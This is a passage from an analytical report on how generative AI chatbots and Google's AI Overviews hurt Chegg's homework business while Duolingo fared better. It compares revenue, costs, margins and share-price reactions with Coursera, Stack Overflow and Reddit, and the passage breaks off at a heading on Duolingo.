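| Mid-2024 to mid-2026 | about $421 million | 82% | Chatbots, Google, Chegg's own cutbacks |

AI Overviews can explain at most about 82% of the fall, because the rest happened before they could have had much effect. The 2% of the fall that came in 2022 understates the effect of the pandemic boom ending, because Busuu's revenue offset part of the loss. Chatbots are the most likely cause of most of the next 16%, given what happened to sign-ups in spring 2023, but some of that revenue would probably have been lost anyway. Chegg had also changed its textbook business so that it received only a share of the revenue, which lowered its sales without any students leaving.

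The data now public are not enough to divide the 82% between chatbots and Google. The earlier estimate that AI Overviews might have removed 28% of Chegg's visits would account for a little over half of the actual 49% loss. But that estimate assumes that students looking for homework answers behave like ordinary Google users, and the true figure could be much higher or lower.

Rosensweig blamed OpenAI as well as Google. In November 2025, while Chegg was suing Google for damages, he told analysts that the old business couldn't compete with what Google had done or with "the fact that OpenAI is what it is".

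## What happened to comparable companies

Comparing Chegg with other companies can test explanations that the timing of events at Chegg can't tell apart. If chatbots hurt Chegg by answering questions, other answer services should have suffered too, however their users found them. If lost search traffic hurt Chegg, other companies that rely on search should have suffered, whatever they sell. If Chegg was simply badly run, its competitors should have done much better.

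Other homework services are hard to compare with Chegg because Course Hero, Quizlet and Brainly are privately owned and don't publish accounts, and Google doesn't report results for its homework app, Photomath. The language companies Babbel, Speak and Preply are private too. Better evidence comes from Chegg's own language app, a large seller of online courses, and free question-and-answer websites.

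### Chegg's other businesses

Chegg has owned Busuu since 2022. According to Chegg's annual figures, revenue from Academic Services, which includes the homework service, fell by 52% between 2023 and 2025, while revenue from Chegg Skilling, which includes Busuu, fell by 11%. This is evidence against poor management as the cause of the collapse, since bad management should have hurt both businesses.

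Chegg (2025) reported that Busuu's revenue grew by 15% in the second quarter of 2025. In the same quarter, revenue from all of Chegg's subscriptions, which then included Busuu, fell by 39%. Without Busuu's roughly $12 million, the drop was about 43%.

The job-training courses must therefore have done badly. Chegg doesn't report their revenue separately in its annual figures, but it expected Busuu to bring in about $48 million in 2025, which would leave about $21 million for job training. That would be a fall of about 36% if Busuu grew by 15% over the whole year, and of a fifth even if Busuu didn't grow at all. Chegg may have caused some of this fall itself, because it had spent the previous twelve months replacing its courses. It said enrolments in its new programmes rose by 16% in one quarter.

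Most of Busuu's growth came from employers. Revenue from business customers rose by 39% and revenue from consumers by 6%. For those two rates to average 15%, businesses must have supplied about 27% of Busuu's revenue a year earlier:

27% × 39% + 73% × 6% ≈ 15%

Business customers contributed about 70% of Busuu's growth. Its consumer business, which most resembles Duolingo, was growing slowly. Duolingo's revenue rose by 41% in the same quarter, even though both companies sell language lessons through an app to people who could practise with ChatGPT instead. The gap must have more to do with differences between the two companies than with AI's effect on language learning.

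Chegg's management favoured Busuu and job training over homework help, so the comparison within Chegg may partly reflect that choice. But in the summer of 2025 Chegg was still adding features to Chegg Study, including a planning tool and a voice interface, so neglect is a poor explanation for losses on that scale.

Skilling has weakened since then. The table compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. The first-quarter figures come from results that Chegg (2026) published in May, and the first three Academic Services figures are calculated from Chegg's rounded growth rates.

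| Quarter | Chegg Skilling | Academic Services |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +11% | about −57% |
| Q1 2026 | +9% | about −57% |
| Q2 2026 | +2% | about −61% |
| Q3 2026 | −6% | −50% |

These figures don't show whether Busuu or job training was responsible for the slowdown. Chegg told investors in the summer of 2026 that it was turning Busuu, its language app, into a "performance platform" that would coach people for client calls, presentations and interviews. Chegg's September announcement, *New Research Reveals Second-Language Anxiety Is Causing Employees to Stay Silent* (2026), presented the app the same way. Chegg may have moved away from ordinary language lessons because consumers were losing interest, or only because employers had been the faster-growing customers.

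### Online courses

Coursera sells online courses, many of them from universities. In May 2026 it completed a merger with Udemy, a marketplace where independent teachers sell individual courses. *Coursera Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Edgeman, 2026) reports that the combined company had revenue of $377 million in the third quarter. That was about 3% less than the two companies' total revenue a year earlier.

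The decline came from consumers, who spent 9% less, while revenue from businesses and other organisations rose by 2%. Coursera's chief executive, Greg Hart, blamed changes in web traffic, search engines and the way people discover courses, as well as weak consumer confidence at a time of inflation.

Chegg's managers also blame search, but Chegg's Academic Services revenue fell by 50% in the same quarter. Coursera may depend less on Google, though Edgeman gives no figure for the share of its visitors who come from there. The products also differ. An AI answer can finish a homework problem, but it can't provide a certificate to show an employer, so at most it can lead someone to decide they don't need the course.

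Coursera's narrowest consumer products did worst. Subscriptions to its whole catalogue kept growing, while subscriptions to individual certificates and one-off purchases on Udemy were weak. This is roughly the pattern to expect if chatbots are replacing courses, because someone who wants help with one spreadsheet technique can ask a chatbot, while someone changing careers needs much more. But Coursera may have kept some of these customers, who could have switched from a single certificate to the full catalogue.

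Business customers held up better than consumers at both Busuu and Coursera. Employers usually buy training through salespeople or partners, so a change to Google's results page doesn't stop sellers from reaching them. Employers may also want records of what their staff have completed, which a chatbot conversation doesn't provide.

Coursera's business customers still showed signs of weakness. Their number fell by 4%, to 11,897, and most of those who left had small contracts. Net retention was 93%, meaning that existing customers were spending about 7% less than a year earlier, so Coursera needed new ones to keep revenue growing. Contracts delay the effect of lost demand, much as annual plans do at Duolingo, so business revenue could weaken later.

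### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Researchers have studied free question-and-answer sites more closely than education companies. Stack Overflow, where programmers post questions and volunteers answer them, is the most useful comparison. Like Chegg's students, its users have a specific problem and want a worked answer. But Stack Overflow is free, so its users didn't save a subscription fee by switching to ChatGPT.

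The 2023 study *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow with posts on four other platforms that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. It estimated that ChatGPT had reduced posting on Stack Overflow by 15.6% relative to those platforms. In the 2024 version, which covered the first six months after ChatGPT's release, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs estimated a 25% reduction.

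*LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found a similar drop of 26% in the number of questions with an accepted answer, from 212,775 to 157,187. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers only compared counts from before and after ChatGPT, and some of the drop could have happened without it.

These early losses came about a year before Google launched AI Overviews, so Google's AI answers can't have caused them. They are good evidence that chatbots can draw users away from an answer site on their own, at least in programming. Chegg's revenue fell by only 7% in 2023, less than posting on Stack Overflow, which is consistent with chatbots becoming good at programming first.

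Questions on Stack Overflow have become more advanced since ChatGPT's release. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used AI to sort a sample of 54,600 questions, mostly about the programming language Python, by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about a third before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%.

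The change in the shares of basic and advanced questions doesn't directly show how many questions were lost, but it allows a rough estimate. If programmers asked as many advanced questions as before, the total would have fallen by about 72% and the number of basic questions by about 94%. The losses would be smaller if programmers asked more advanced questions than before, and larger if they asked fewer.

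Han and colleagues also found that common topics, such as loops, declined relative to specialised ones. They argue that AI performs best on topics with the most examples to learn from. They found no similar shift in data from 2019 to 2022, so it probably wasn't just an old trend continuing.

This is bad news for a company like Chegg, whose catalogue is mostly standard problems that thousands of students solve every year. Its customers also resemble the users Stack Overflow lost first. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarises earlier work by Burtch and others, who found that the decline was concentrated among newer users without strong ties to the site, while experienced contributors stayed. Chegg's students typically subscribe for a few months and have no community that would give them a reason to stay.

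### Why Reddit didn't follow

Other question-and-answer communities did much better. The discussion site Reddit hosts thousands of communities, including many where people ask for practical advice. Gao and Hahn, Burtch and others, and Koonchanok looked for an effect of ChatGPT on Reddit, while Xue and others re-examined Stack Overflow. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) collected these estimates and added their own in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*.

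| Study | What it measured | Comparison | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Del Rio-Chanona and others, 2024 | Stack Overflow | Other websites | −25% |
| Xue and others, 2026 | Stack Overflow | Within Stack Overflow | −14% on average |
| Gao and Hahn, 2025 | 17 Reddit advice communities | Same communities a year earlier | −8.3% |
| Burtch and others, 2024 | Reddit developer communities | Same communities a year earlier | No decline |
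| Koonchanok, 2026 | A test-preparation community | None | No decline |
| Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026 | 26 Reddit advice communities | 90 Reddit hobby communities | +5.1% |

Ibrahim and Zaki compared communities for subjects such as law, personal finance and technical support with communities for hobbies such as knitting and houseplants, where ChatGPT is a less obvious replacement. They used data from the six months after ChatGPT's release and the same months a year earlier. They estimated an increase of 5.1%, which could be due to chance, but their results rule out a decline of more than 3.4%.

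They also checked whether AI-written posts were hiding a fall in human-written ones. By 2024 and 2025, the share of posts written by AI had risen by only 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones, probably too little to hide even the 8.3% fall that Gao and Hahn reported.

The difference from Stack Overflow may come from the kinds of questions people ask. Someone who asks about a dispute with a landlord often wants to hear from people who have been through it, and can't easily check a chatbot's answer. A programmer can test the answer by running the code. A student with a chemistry problem is somewhere in between, because the problem has one correct answer but often no quick way to test it. This is a guess, because the studies don't compare people's reasons for asking.

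Ibrahim and Zaki also show how easily an old trend can look like an effect of AI. After ChatGPT came out, posts in communities where people ask questions out of curiosity fell by 18.3% relative to the hobby groups. But when the researchers ran the same calculation for 66 dates before its release, they found that these communities had already been losing about 18% a year.

Chegg's annual revenue can mislead in the same way. Revenue growth fell by 21 percentage points in 2022, from 20% to −1%, almost entirely before ChatGPT was released. It fell by only another 6 points in 2023. The evidence for an AI effect in 2023 therefore has to come from the sudden drop in sign-ups that spring.

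### Google's answers don't hurt every site

In the Wikipedia study described earlier, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that English Wikipedia loses about 100 million search visits a month to AI Overviews. As a percentage, that loss is far smaller than Chegg's. Wikipedia also doesn't need to turn readers into subscribers, so a lost visit harms it less.

Reddit may even have gained. Ibrahim and Zaki cite research by Zhang and others which found that AI Overviews increased daily comments in the affected Reddit communities by 12%, with no detectable change in posts. Google's answers can send people to a discussion as well as replace one. How much AI Overviews hurt a site therefore depends on both its reliance on search and whether people still want what it offers after reading the summary. For many homework problems, people who have read the summary no longer want Chegg's worked solution.

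### Research on education companies

No published study appears to estimate how much AI reduced demand for Chegg or any other education company. The Illinois programming study comes close, and suggests that Chegg's competitors were also losing users, but it has no sales data.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses ten years of records from ALEKS, mathematics software from the publisher McGraw Hill, where four of the five researchers work. The records include 3.2 million learning interactions. The researchers compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require using an interactive graph. They concluded that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned.

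This is evidence that students use AI to get through their work, but not that McGraw Hill lost customers. When an instructor requires ALEKS, a student who gets every answer from ChatGPT still has to enter those answers in ALEKS. A student who uses ChatGPT instead of Chegg has no such reason to keep Chegg. So whether a company loses money when students turn to AI depends partly on who decides to buy its product.

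### Product type or source of customers?

The table compares the main cases. The dates and measures differ, so only the large gaps mean much. The figures for Stack Overflow and Wikipedia are estimates of AI's effect, while the others are year-over-year changes in revenue from all causes.

| Product | How customers arrive | Latest figure | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chegg's homework help | Largely through search | Revenue −50%, Q3 2026 | Lower traffic, generative AI |
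| Busuu | As consumers, or through employers | Revenue +15%, Q2 2025 | Investment in the product |
| Coursera and Udemy, consumers | Partly through search | Revenue −9%, Q3 2026 | Search changes, weak consumer confidence |
| Coursera and Udemy, organisations | Through contracts | Revenue +2%, Q3 2026 | – |
| Duolingo | Word of mouth and social media | Revenue +14%, Q3 2026 | Slower growth from putting users before revenue |
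| Stack Overflow | With a specific programming question | Posts −14% to −25% | ChatGPT |
| English Wikipedia | Largely through search | Daily visits about −15% | AI Overviews |

The type of product seems to matter most. Services that answer standard questions lost many users, including a free one that declined before AI Overviews existed. Services built around a long course, a habit or contact with other people did better. The difference is hard to explain by management alone, because Busuu was growing under the same executives who were losing half of Chegg's homework business.

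The source of customers probably matters too. Revenue from employers was steadier than revenue from consumers in both cases where separate figures are available, and Chegg and Coursera both report trouble with search. But the two explanations overlap, because people with a specific question are also the most likely to type it into Google. A homework service that didn't rely on search to find customers would help to distinguish them. Chegg was testing something close to that in the summer of 2025, when it had 23 pilot programmes to offer its service through colleges, up from 5 at the start of the year. It didn't report the outcome of the pilots in its results for the first half of 2026.

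Differences between individual companies are also large. Like Duolingo, Busuu sells language lessons, but its consumer business grew slowly. A homework company with a stronger brand or a better free product might have lost less than Chegg. Outsiders can't measure how much of Chegg's loss was specific to Chegg without financial accounts from Course Hero, Quizlet or Brainly.

The choice of cases probably makes the pattern look clearer than it is. Commentators write about Chegg because it collapsed and about Duolingo because people expected it to collapse. A small homework service that kept its customers would attract little attention, as would a language app that closed. Listed companies are also unusual because they had to grow large before AI arrived. Sales can be hard to follow even for listed companies, as they will be for Udemy now that its results are part of Coursera's.

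## What AI saved the two companies

Chegg and Duolingo both credit AI with lowering their costs. Testing that claim requires separating the cost of each answer or lesson from total spending, which can also fall because a company loses customers. Suppose a homework service pays experts $4 each for 1,000 answers. If AI cuts the cost of an answer to $1, the bill drops from $4,000 to $1,000. The bill also drops to $1,000 if three quarters of the students leave and the service buys only 250 answers at $4 each.

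Chegg's statements tend to mix savings from AI with savings from restructuring. In Chegg's results for the fourth quarter of 2025, Longo credited lower expenses to "our adoption of AI, along with our new business structure". Chegg had created that structure partly by laying off 45% of its staff after demand collapsed.

### Chegg's cheaper answers

Students used to wait for a human expert to write the solution to any question that wasn't already in Chegg's library. From 2023, AI wrote more of the answers. *Chegg bets big on the AI that nearly broke it* (Jones, 2025) reports that the experts' job became checking them. According to The Wall Street Journal, Chegg has said that an automated answer costs about a quarter as much as a human one.

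Chegg's figures for 2024 support the claim that answers got cheaper. Chegg includes the cost of producing solutions in its capital spending, which fell by 10% that year, from $83 million to $75 million. Students asked 66% more questions, and Chegg added nearly 26 million solutions to its library, according to its *CHGG Q4 2024 Earnings Call*. Capital spending per question therefore fell by about 46%.

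That is only a rough measure. Capital spending also covers software, and students may have been asking smaller questions because Chegg had made it easier to submit them. But output rose while spending fell, which is hard to explain without a real saving.

Cheaper answers explain only part of the later cuts. Capital spending dropped to $28 million in 2025, and Chegg planned to cut it by another 60% in 2026, to about $11 million. Managers credit AI with these reductions too, but they also said that about 90% of the 2026 money would go to Skilling, which leaves roughly $1 million for homework help. Even if Chegg had spent all $75 million of its 2024 capital spending on human-written answers, producing the same number at a quarter of the cost would take $19 million. Most of the drop from there to $1 million must come from answering fewer questions or from no longer investing in the product.

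### The larger cuts at Chegg

Chegg's adjusted expenses, which leave out one-time charges and the cost of paying staff in shares, were $536 million in 2024. In November 2025, Chegg told investors it was on track to cut them to under $250 million in 2026. It should manage that easily, since it spent $116 million in the first half of the year and, if it keeps to the second quarter's pace, will spend about $225 million over the full year.

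But revenue has fallen even faster. The table's 2026 estimate is Chegg's revenue for the first three quarters, including $63.3 million in the first, plus its fourth-quarter forecast.

| | 2024 | 2026 (estimate) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $618 million | $201 million | −67% |
| Adjusted expenses | $536 million | $225 million | −58% |
| Expenses per dollar of revenue | $0.87 | $1.12 | +29% |

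Chegg is spending more for each dollar of revenue. If AI had made it much more efficient, it should be spending less. AI may still have saved it some money, because a shrinking company always has some costs it can't cut quickly, and Chegg's position might have been worse without AI. But lost revenue is enough to explain why Chegg had to cut costs.

Chegg's cuts were mostly to staff costs. Its 2025 annual report lists reductions in employee costs totaling about $135 million, of which around $53 million was a lower charge for paying staff in shares. Chegg also spent $22 million less on paid marketing. Payments to contractors fell by only about $12 million, although that figure excludes any expert answers Chegg counted as capital spending.

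Chegg expected to reduce its 2026 expenses by $100 million to $110 million alongside the October 2025 layoffs, according to Fortune. The plan probably included savings besides pay, since the total comes to about $270,000 for each of the 388 jobs cut. Chegg attributed its roughly 640 job cuts in 2025 to lost demand and didn't say that AI had taken over anyone's work.

AI may have helped the remaining staff do more. Chegg's spending on research and development fell by 74%, from $28.7 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $7.4 million a year later, and programmers can work faster with AI tools. But Chegg had also stopped trying to grow its homework business, so it had much less to develop.

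In August 2026 Longo told investors that AI was "driving meaningful gains in profitability and cash generation". Chegg's accounts for that quarter show little evidence of gains in profitability. Adjusted EBITDA was 61% lower than a year earlier and fell from 22% of revenue to 17%. The net loss shrank from $35.7 million to $3.0 million, but the earlier loss included about $35 million of one-time charges.

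The claim about cash is better supported. Chegg's free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital spending, rose from $3.8 million in the first half of 2025 to $9.5 million in the first half of 2026. The increase came entirely from lower capital spending. Cash from operations fell, though Chegg was also paying $14.4 million in severance. AI could explain some of the improvement, but a company can always raise its free cash flow for a while by investing less.

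### Why cheaper answers didn't protect Chegg's margin

Chegg's gross margin fell from 66% in the second quarter of 2025 to 55% a year later. The table shows revenue and direct costs in millions of dollars. Some quarterly figures were calculated by subtracting one published total from another, and the last row uses the forecast reported by EconoTimes.

| Quarter | Revenue | Direct costs | Gross margin |
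|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 143.5 | 45.6 | 68% |
| Q1 2025 | 121.4 | 54.0 | 56% |
| Q2 2025 | 105.1 | 35.5 | 66% |
| Q3 2025 | 77.7 | 31.7 | 59% |
| Q4 2025 | 72.7 | 31.0 | 57% |
| Q1 2026 | 63.3 | 25.4 | 60% |
| Q2 2026 | 51.8 | 23.6 | 55% |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | 38–40 | about 21 | 46–48% |

The dip in early 2025 is misleading because Chegg abandoned some of its content and software that year and recorded $16.2 million of their cost early, apparently all in the first quarter. Without that charge, the quarter's margin would have been about 69%.

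The main reason for the later decline is that Chegg is still recording the cost of old answers. It spreads the cost of content evenly over five years, so if it paid an expert $5 for a solution in 2022, it recorded $1 of that cost each year through 2026, however few students looked at the solution. AI makes new answers cheaper, but it can't reduce what Chegg has already spent.

The saving arrives slowly. Suppose a company that has long spent $80 million a year on content cuts this to $10 million. Its yearly charge falls to $66 million in the first year, then to $52 million, $38 million, $24 million and finally $10 million. If its revenue halves every year over the same period, the charge takes up a growing share of revenue for the first four years.

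Chegg's depreciation and amortisation, the charge for past investment, fell by 20% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, from $16.2 million to $13.0 million. Revenue fell by 51%, so the charge rose from 15% of revenue to 25%. If Chegg counted all of it as a direct cost, this increase would explain about 10 of the 12 percentage points by which the gross margin fell. The true share is somewhat smaller because part of the charge belongs to other expenses.

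Chegg's subscribers also pay a flat monthly fee, so they can use up some of the saving by asking more questions, and Chegg can't charge extra for the answers. In the third quarter of 2024, the average subscriber asked about twice as many questions as a year before. If each answer cost a quarter as much as before, Chegg's spending on answers per subscriber would have fallen by half instead of three quarters.

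The mix of products may also have lowered Chegg's overall gross margin. Skilling supplied about a third of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, up from about a sixth a year earlier, and it includes live language classes, which need teachers. Chegg doesn't publish a separate gross margin for Skilling, so outsiders can't tell whether it had this effect.

The costs that fell in 2025 mostly had little to do with AI. Chegg's direct costs were $28.8 million lower than in 2024, and $16.3 million of that came from payment processing and similar fees, mainly because fewer people were paying. Spending on web hosting fell by $4.0 million and spending on contractors by $2.4 million.

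### Duolingo's contractors and courses

Duolingo has used AI mainly to produce more with a growing staff, but at the end of 2023 it stopped working with about 10% of its contractors. A spokesperson told Bloomberg in January 2024 that the company needed fewer people for some of the work the contractors did, partly because of AI. This is a clearer case of AI replacing labour than any of Chegg's layoffs, because Duolingo's revenue was growing by more than 40% a year and it had no need to shrink. Duolingo didn't say how much money the cut saved.

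Duolingo used AI to create the 148 courses it released in April 2025. According to its announcement, these took about one year to develop, while its first 100 courses had taken about 12. Staff built a base course in a language such as Japanese, then used AI to adapt it for speakers of many other languages. Most of the new courses covered only beginner levels.

Anyone can see the courses in the app, but their existence doesn't show that Duolingo saved money, because without AI it would probably not have paid people to write most of them. A Japanese course for speakers of a less common language might never attract enough learners to cover the cost of making it by hand. AI made such courses worth producing, which benefits Duolingo but didn't reduce its spending.

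The same is true of product development. By autumn 2026, Duolingo was running about 90% more experiments than a year earlier with 10% more staff, or roughly 73% more per employee. Research and development costs rose by only 30%, so the cost per experiment fell by around a third. AI coding tools are a likely cause, though Duolingo's figures don't separate their effect from that of better internal software or smaller experiments. If AI makes it easy to test trivial changes, the number of experiments will rise faster than their value.

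### Video Call and the end of Max

Duolingo's Video Call is the best example of a falling cost at either company. Sanders reports that, according to von Ahn, a call cost about $0.30 when the feature was new and now costs well under $0.01. Von Ahn attributed the drop mainly to a switch to open-source or open-weight models. Companies can download these models and run them on their own or rented computers, so Duolingo doesn't have to pay a developer such as OpenAI for each use.

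The old cost made a separate, more expensive subscription necessary. In the earlier example of an $84 annual plan, Duolingo had about $61 left after paying the app store and its other direct costs. A learner who made ten calls a month would have cost it another $36 a year at $0.30 a call. At less than a cent a call, the same learner costs under $1.20. (The ten calls are a guess.)

The lower cost per call also explains how Duolingo could offer Video Call to ten times as many learners without spending more. If the new users call as often as Max subscribers did, the number of calls rises tenfold, but each costs less than a thirtieth as much, so the total cost falls to less than a third. The lower cost also removed the main reason for offering Max.

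Duolingo's gross margin followed the cost of AI fairly closely. According to its quarterly results, the margin was 73.4% in the second quarter of 2024, before Video Call came out. As more people used Max, it fell to 72.9% in the third quarter, 71.9% in the fourth and 71.1% in the first quarter of 2025. It then recovered to 72.4% and 72.5% in the next two quarters.

Duolingo's management had expected that moving Video Call to Super would lower the company's margin to roughly 69% in 2026. Instead, the margin was 72.6% in the second quarter, a difference worth about $11 million, and reached a record in the third. Cheaper AI probably explains much of the difference, but the margin can also rise when app stores take a smaller share of payments.

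For most of this period, Duolingo was reducing a cost that AI had created. The company paid nothing for video calls before September 2024, and in mid-2026 its gross margin was still slightly below its spring 2024 level. The record gross margin in the third quarter is the first sign of a gain beyond recovering that cost. Even then, Duolingo's operating income fell because it spent more on development.

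### Who keeps a saving that every company can make

A company keeps a saving as profit only if its competitors can't make the same saving or its customers have another reason to stay. Suppose two homework services each charge $20 a month and spend $8 per subscriber on expert answers. AI cuts that to $2 for both, so each makes $6 more profit per subscriber. One lowers its price to $18 to win students from the other, which has to follow. Either can gain by cutting its price again until it reaches around $14, where both earn the same profit per subscriber as at the start and students get the whole $6 saving.

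If only one of them could use AI, it could charge $19, take many of its rival's customers and keep most of the saving, because the rival couldn't cut its own price very far without losing money.

Chegg's managers expected this. In September 2023 Schultz predicted that content and its quality would be "100% commoditized" within two to three years, meaning that customers would see no difference between suppliers' answers. He told Fore and Suarez (2023), in *Chegg got its "ass kicked" by AI*, that Chegg would still have an advantage because it was building models for particular subjects. But by early 2025 Chegg was planning to let students choose ChatGPT, and later Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek, on its own site. The feature may have been useful, but it meant Chegg was selling access to models its customers could also use directly.

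Chegg's case was harsher than the example because its new competitors gave answers away. OpenAI could fund free users with investors' money and subscriptions, and Google had advertising. Chegg kept charging $19.95 a month for its main bundle, which Jones points out was about the same as the paid version of ChatGPT. Colleges were also starting to provide ChatGPT accounts to their students. Chegg's revenue per subscriber hardly changed up to mid-2025, so students got the saving by going elsewhere rather than through lower prices at Chegg.

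Duolingo's learners have also received much of the saving, but as a better product, since the cheaper Super plan now includes Video Call. Rival language apps can also run open-weight models, and ChatGPT already offers spoken conversation, so Duolingo would have struggled to keep charging extra for the feature.

Duolingo has avoided a general price war so far. In the third quarter of 2026 its subscription bookings grew by 16% and its paid subscribers by 14%, so the average subscriber doesn't seem to have been paying less. Its customers are also paying for the streak, the reminders and an app they already like, and a competitor can't copy these just by downloading a model. Duolingo therefore has a better chance than Chegg of keeping some of what AI saves it, but it could still lose that money if rivals offer equally good courses for less.

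### What outsiders can check

People outside the two companies can test some of the main claims much more fully than others. Published accounts are good evidence of how much a company spent, but they don't show how much of a fall in spending came from AI, layoffs or lost customers.

| Claim | What outsiders can confirm | What rests on management's word |
|---|---|---|
| Chegg's AI answers cost a quarter of human ones | Capital spending fell in 2024 | The cost of each answer and the number of questions |
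| AI helped Chegg halve its expenses | Expenses are falling as planned | AI's share of the reduction |
| Duolingo makes courses much faster | The courses are in the app | The time and money each one took |
| Duolingo runs more experiments per employee | Development costs rose by 30% | The number and value of the experiments |
| Video Call costs under a cent | Gross margin held up as more people got the feature | The cost per call, before and after |

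Von Ahn's figure for Video Call is the most believable of the unaudited figures. Duolingo acted on it by giving the feature to millions more people, and if calls still cost $0.30, the company's gross margin should have dropped sharply.

A new American accounting rule will help a little. For financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, listed companies must break their main expense lines down into categories such as employee pay and depreciation. Chegg's report for 2027 should therefore show how much of its direct cost comes from old content and how much from staff, but the rule doesn't require a separate figure for AI.

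## What analysts and share prices show

Duolingo's share price fell by about a quarter in November 2025, the day after the company reported that revenue had grown 41%. A year later the price rose when Duolingo reported growth of only 14%. Share prices depend on what investors expect a company to earn over many years, so they can move in the opposite direction to its latest sales.

Suppose a company will pay its owners $1 a share next year, the payment will then grow by 6% a year for ever, and investors want a return of 10% a year. A standard formula values the share like this:

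value = next year's payment ÷ (required return − growth)

The share is worth $1 ÷ (10% − 6%), or $25. If investors lower their growth forecast to 5%, the price drops by a fifth to $20, even though next year's payment hasn't changed and no customer has left.

### Reading a one-day fall

Economists use an *event study* to estimate how much of such a move came from news about the company. The simplest version subtracts the market's return that day from the share's. A more careful version first multiplies the market's return by the share's *beta*, its usual sensitivity to the market. Neither version can separate the effects of two pieces of company news from the same day, so the next step is to check what else the company announced.

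Chegg's shares were down 48% at $9.01 during trading on 2 May 2023 (Newsio, 2023). Duolingo's were down 26% by early afternoon on 6 November 2025, when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was down 1% (Noonan, 2025, *Duolingo Stock Fell 30% After Earnings. Here's What Investors Should Know*). The table uses an assumed market fall of 2% for Chegg's day, which is large for a single day.

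| | Chegg, 2 May 2023 | Duolingo, 6 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the share price | 48% | 26% |
| Fall in the market | 2% (assumed) | 1% |
| Fall left to explain | 46 points | 25 points |
| Latest quarter's revenue | $188 million; analysts expected $185 million | $271.7 million; analysts expected $260 million |
| Forecast for the next quarter | Revenue about 9% below analysts' forecasts | Adjusted EBITDA about 4% below analysts' forecasts |
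| Other news | ChatGPT was slowing sign-ups | User growth would come before near-term revenue |

Movements in the overall market explain almost none of either fall. It is harder to tell which piece of company news mattered. Chegg forecast revenue of $175 million to $178 million when analysts expected $193.6 million, and it stopped giving forecasts beyond the current quarter. That could have caused a sharp fall even if Chegg had not mentioned ChatGPT. But Chegg cited ChatGPT as part of the reason for its weaker outlook, so the effects of the warning and the forecast can't be cleanly separated.

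Business Insider reports that Pearson fell 15% the same day, Duolingo 10% and Udemy 5%. Investors could learn little about demand for Duolingo's language lessons from Chegg's sales forecast, so they were probably reacting to the warning about ChatGPT. This is also a reason to subtract the whole market's return rather than the education sector's, because the sector's return includes part of the effect being measured.

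Investors who sold Duolingo that day misjudged its next two years. Its share price rose from $136 shortly before Chegg's warning to $203 six months later, according to UBS's *Research Disclosures & Disclaimers*. Its daily users grew by more than 50% a year throughout 2023 and 2024. Pearson's shares fell too, and the next day Evans (2023) reported in *Investors pile into Pearson after AI causes crash* that City experts saw the fall as a buying opportunity.

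The Barron's article *Duolingo Earnings Crush Estimates. Why the Stock Is Down 25%* attributes Duolingo's fall in November 2025 to weak guidance caused by the shift towards user growth. The guidance was only about $3 million below what analysts expected for one quarter, far too little to justify a 25% fall by itself, so investors must have been lowering their expectations for later years. They were right to, since bookings growth fell from 33% to 8% within three quarters.

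### The falls that one day leaves out

A one-day study covers only a small part of either company's decline. Duolingo's shares peaked at $540.68 in May 2025, according to StockStory (2025). They lost about half their value before the November results, so roughly four fifths of the drop from the peak to $194.50 came before those results. During those months, Duolingo's user growth slowed, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Google added language practice to Translate. Subtracting the market's return over the whole period can't show which of these developments mattered.

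Chegg had also lost most of its value before the ChatGPT warning. Its shares fell 72%, from about $62 before the slowdown of November 2021 to about $17 just before the warning. Some of that fall came after ChatGPT's release. Mirova's *A trillion dollars race, how ChatGPT affects stock prices* reports a 25% drop after Chegg's February 2023 results. But much of the overall fall reflected the end of the pandemic boom and a bad year for technology shares generally.

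Popular accounts often ignore how far Chegg's shares fell before ChatGPT came out. Sherwood News' *ChatGPT scrambled the Chegg* calls Chegg the biggest loser from generative AI, but measures its fall from a market value of $14 billion in February 2021, 21 months before ChatGPT's release, to $191 million in November 2024.

### Were analysts right about Chegg?

Analysts at banks and research firms rate shares as a buy, a hold or a sell, though the names of the ratings vary. They also set a *price target*, usually the price they expect in about a year.

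Jefferies downgraded Chegg from buy to hold on the day of the 2023 crash. Its analysts argued that Chegg might be unable to keep up with the viral spread of tools like ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2023). Morgan Stanley's Josh Baer cut the bank's price target from $18 to $12, saying AI had "completely overshadowed" the results. By August 2024 the shares traded at $2.93, far below even Baer's target.

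On 30 April 2024 Brent Thill of Jefferies downgraded Chegg to "underperform", a form of sell rating. Bloomberg's *Chegg Slumps as Wall Street Sees AI Threat to Homework-Help Firm* (2024) quotes him as saying the company was "spiraling with no stability in sight". He doubted that Chegg could build an AI product meaningfully better than what students could get for free. The shares fell almost 30% that day, but Chegg had also just issued a weak revenue forecast, so the downgrade may have contributed little to the fall.

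Thill's forecast was one of the best anyone made about Chegg. Revenue fell 39% the following year, and Chegg admits that its AI service attracted fewer new students than it expected. Thill was right about the share price, but his explanation may be wrong or incomplete. Google launched AI Overviews a few weeks after his note, adding another possible cause that his argument hadn't included.

Some analysts became less negative just before the worst losses. In spring 2024 Chegg had no buy ratings, four holds and five sells, according to MarketBeat (2024). Morgan Stanley upgraded it that July and Goldman Sachs followed in August, moving from sell to neutral with a target of $3.75. Three months later the shares were at $1.70, according to Stock Alarm. Goldman cut its target to $1.75, and Morgan Stanley later returned to a negative rating with a target of $1.25, according to headlines collected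 in Moomoo's *Needham Maintains Chegg(CHGG.US) With Hold Rating*. A share that has lost most of its value can look cheap to someone who expects sales to level off, but Chegg's sales did not level off.

### The dispute over Duolingo

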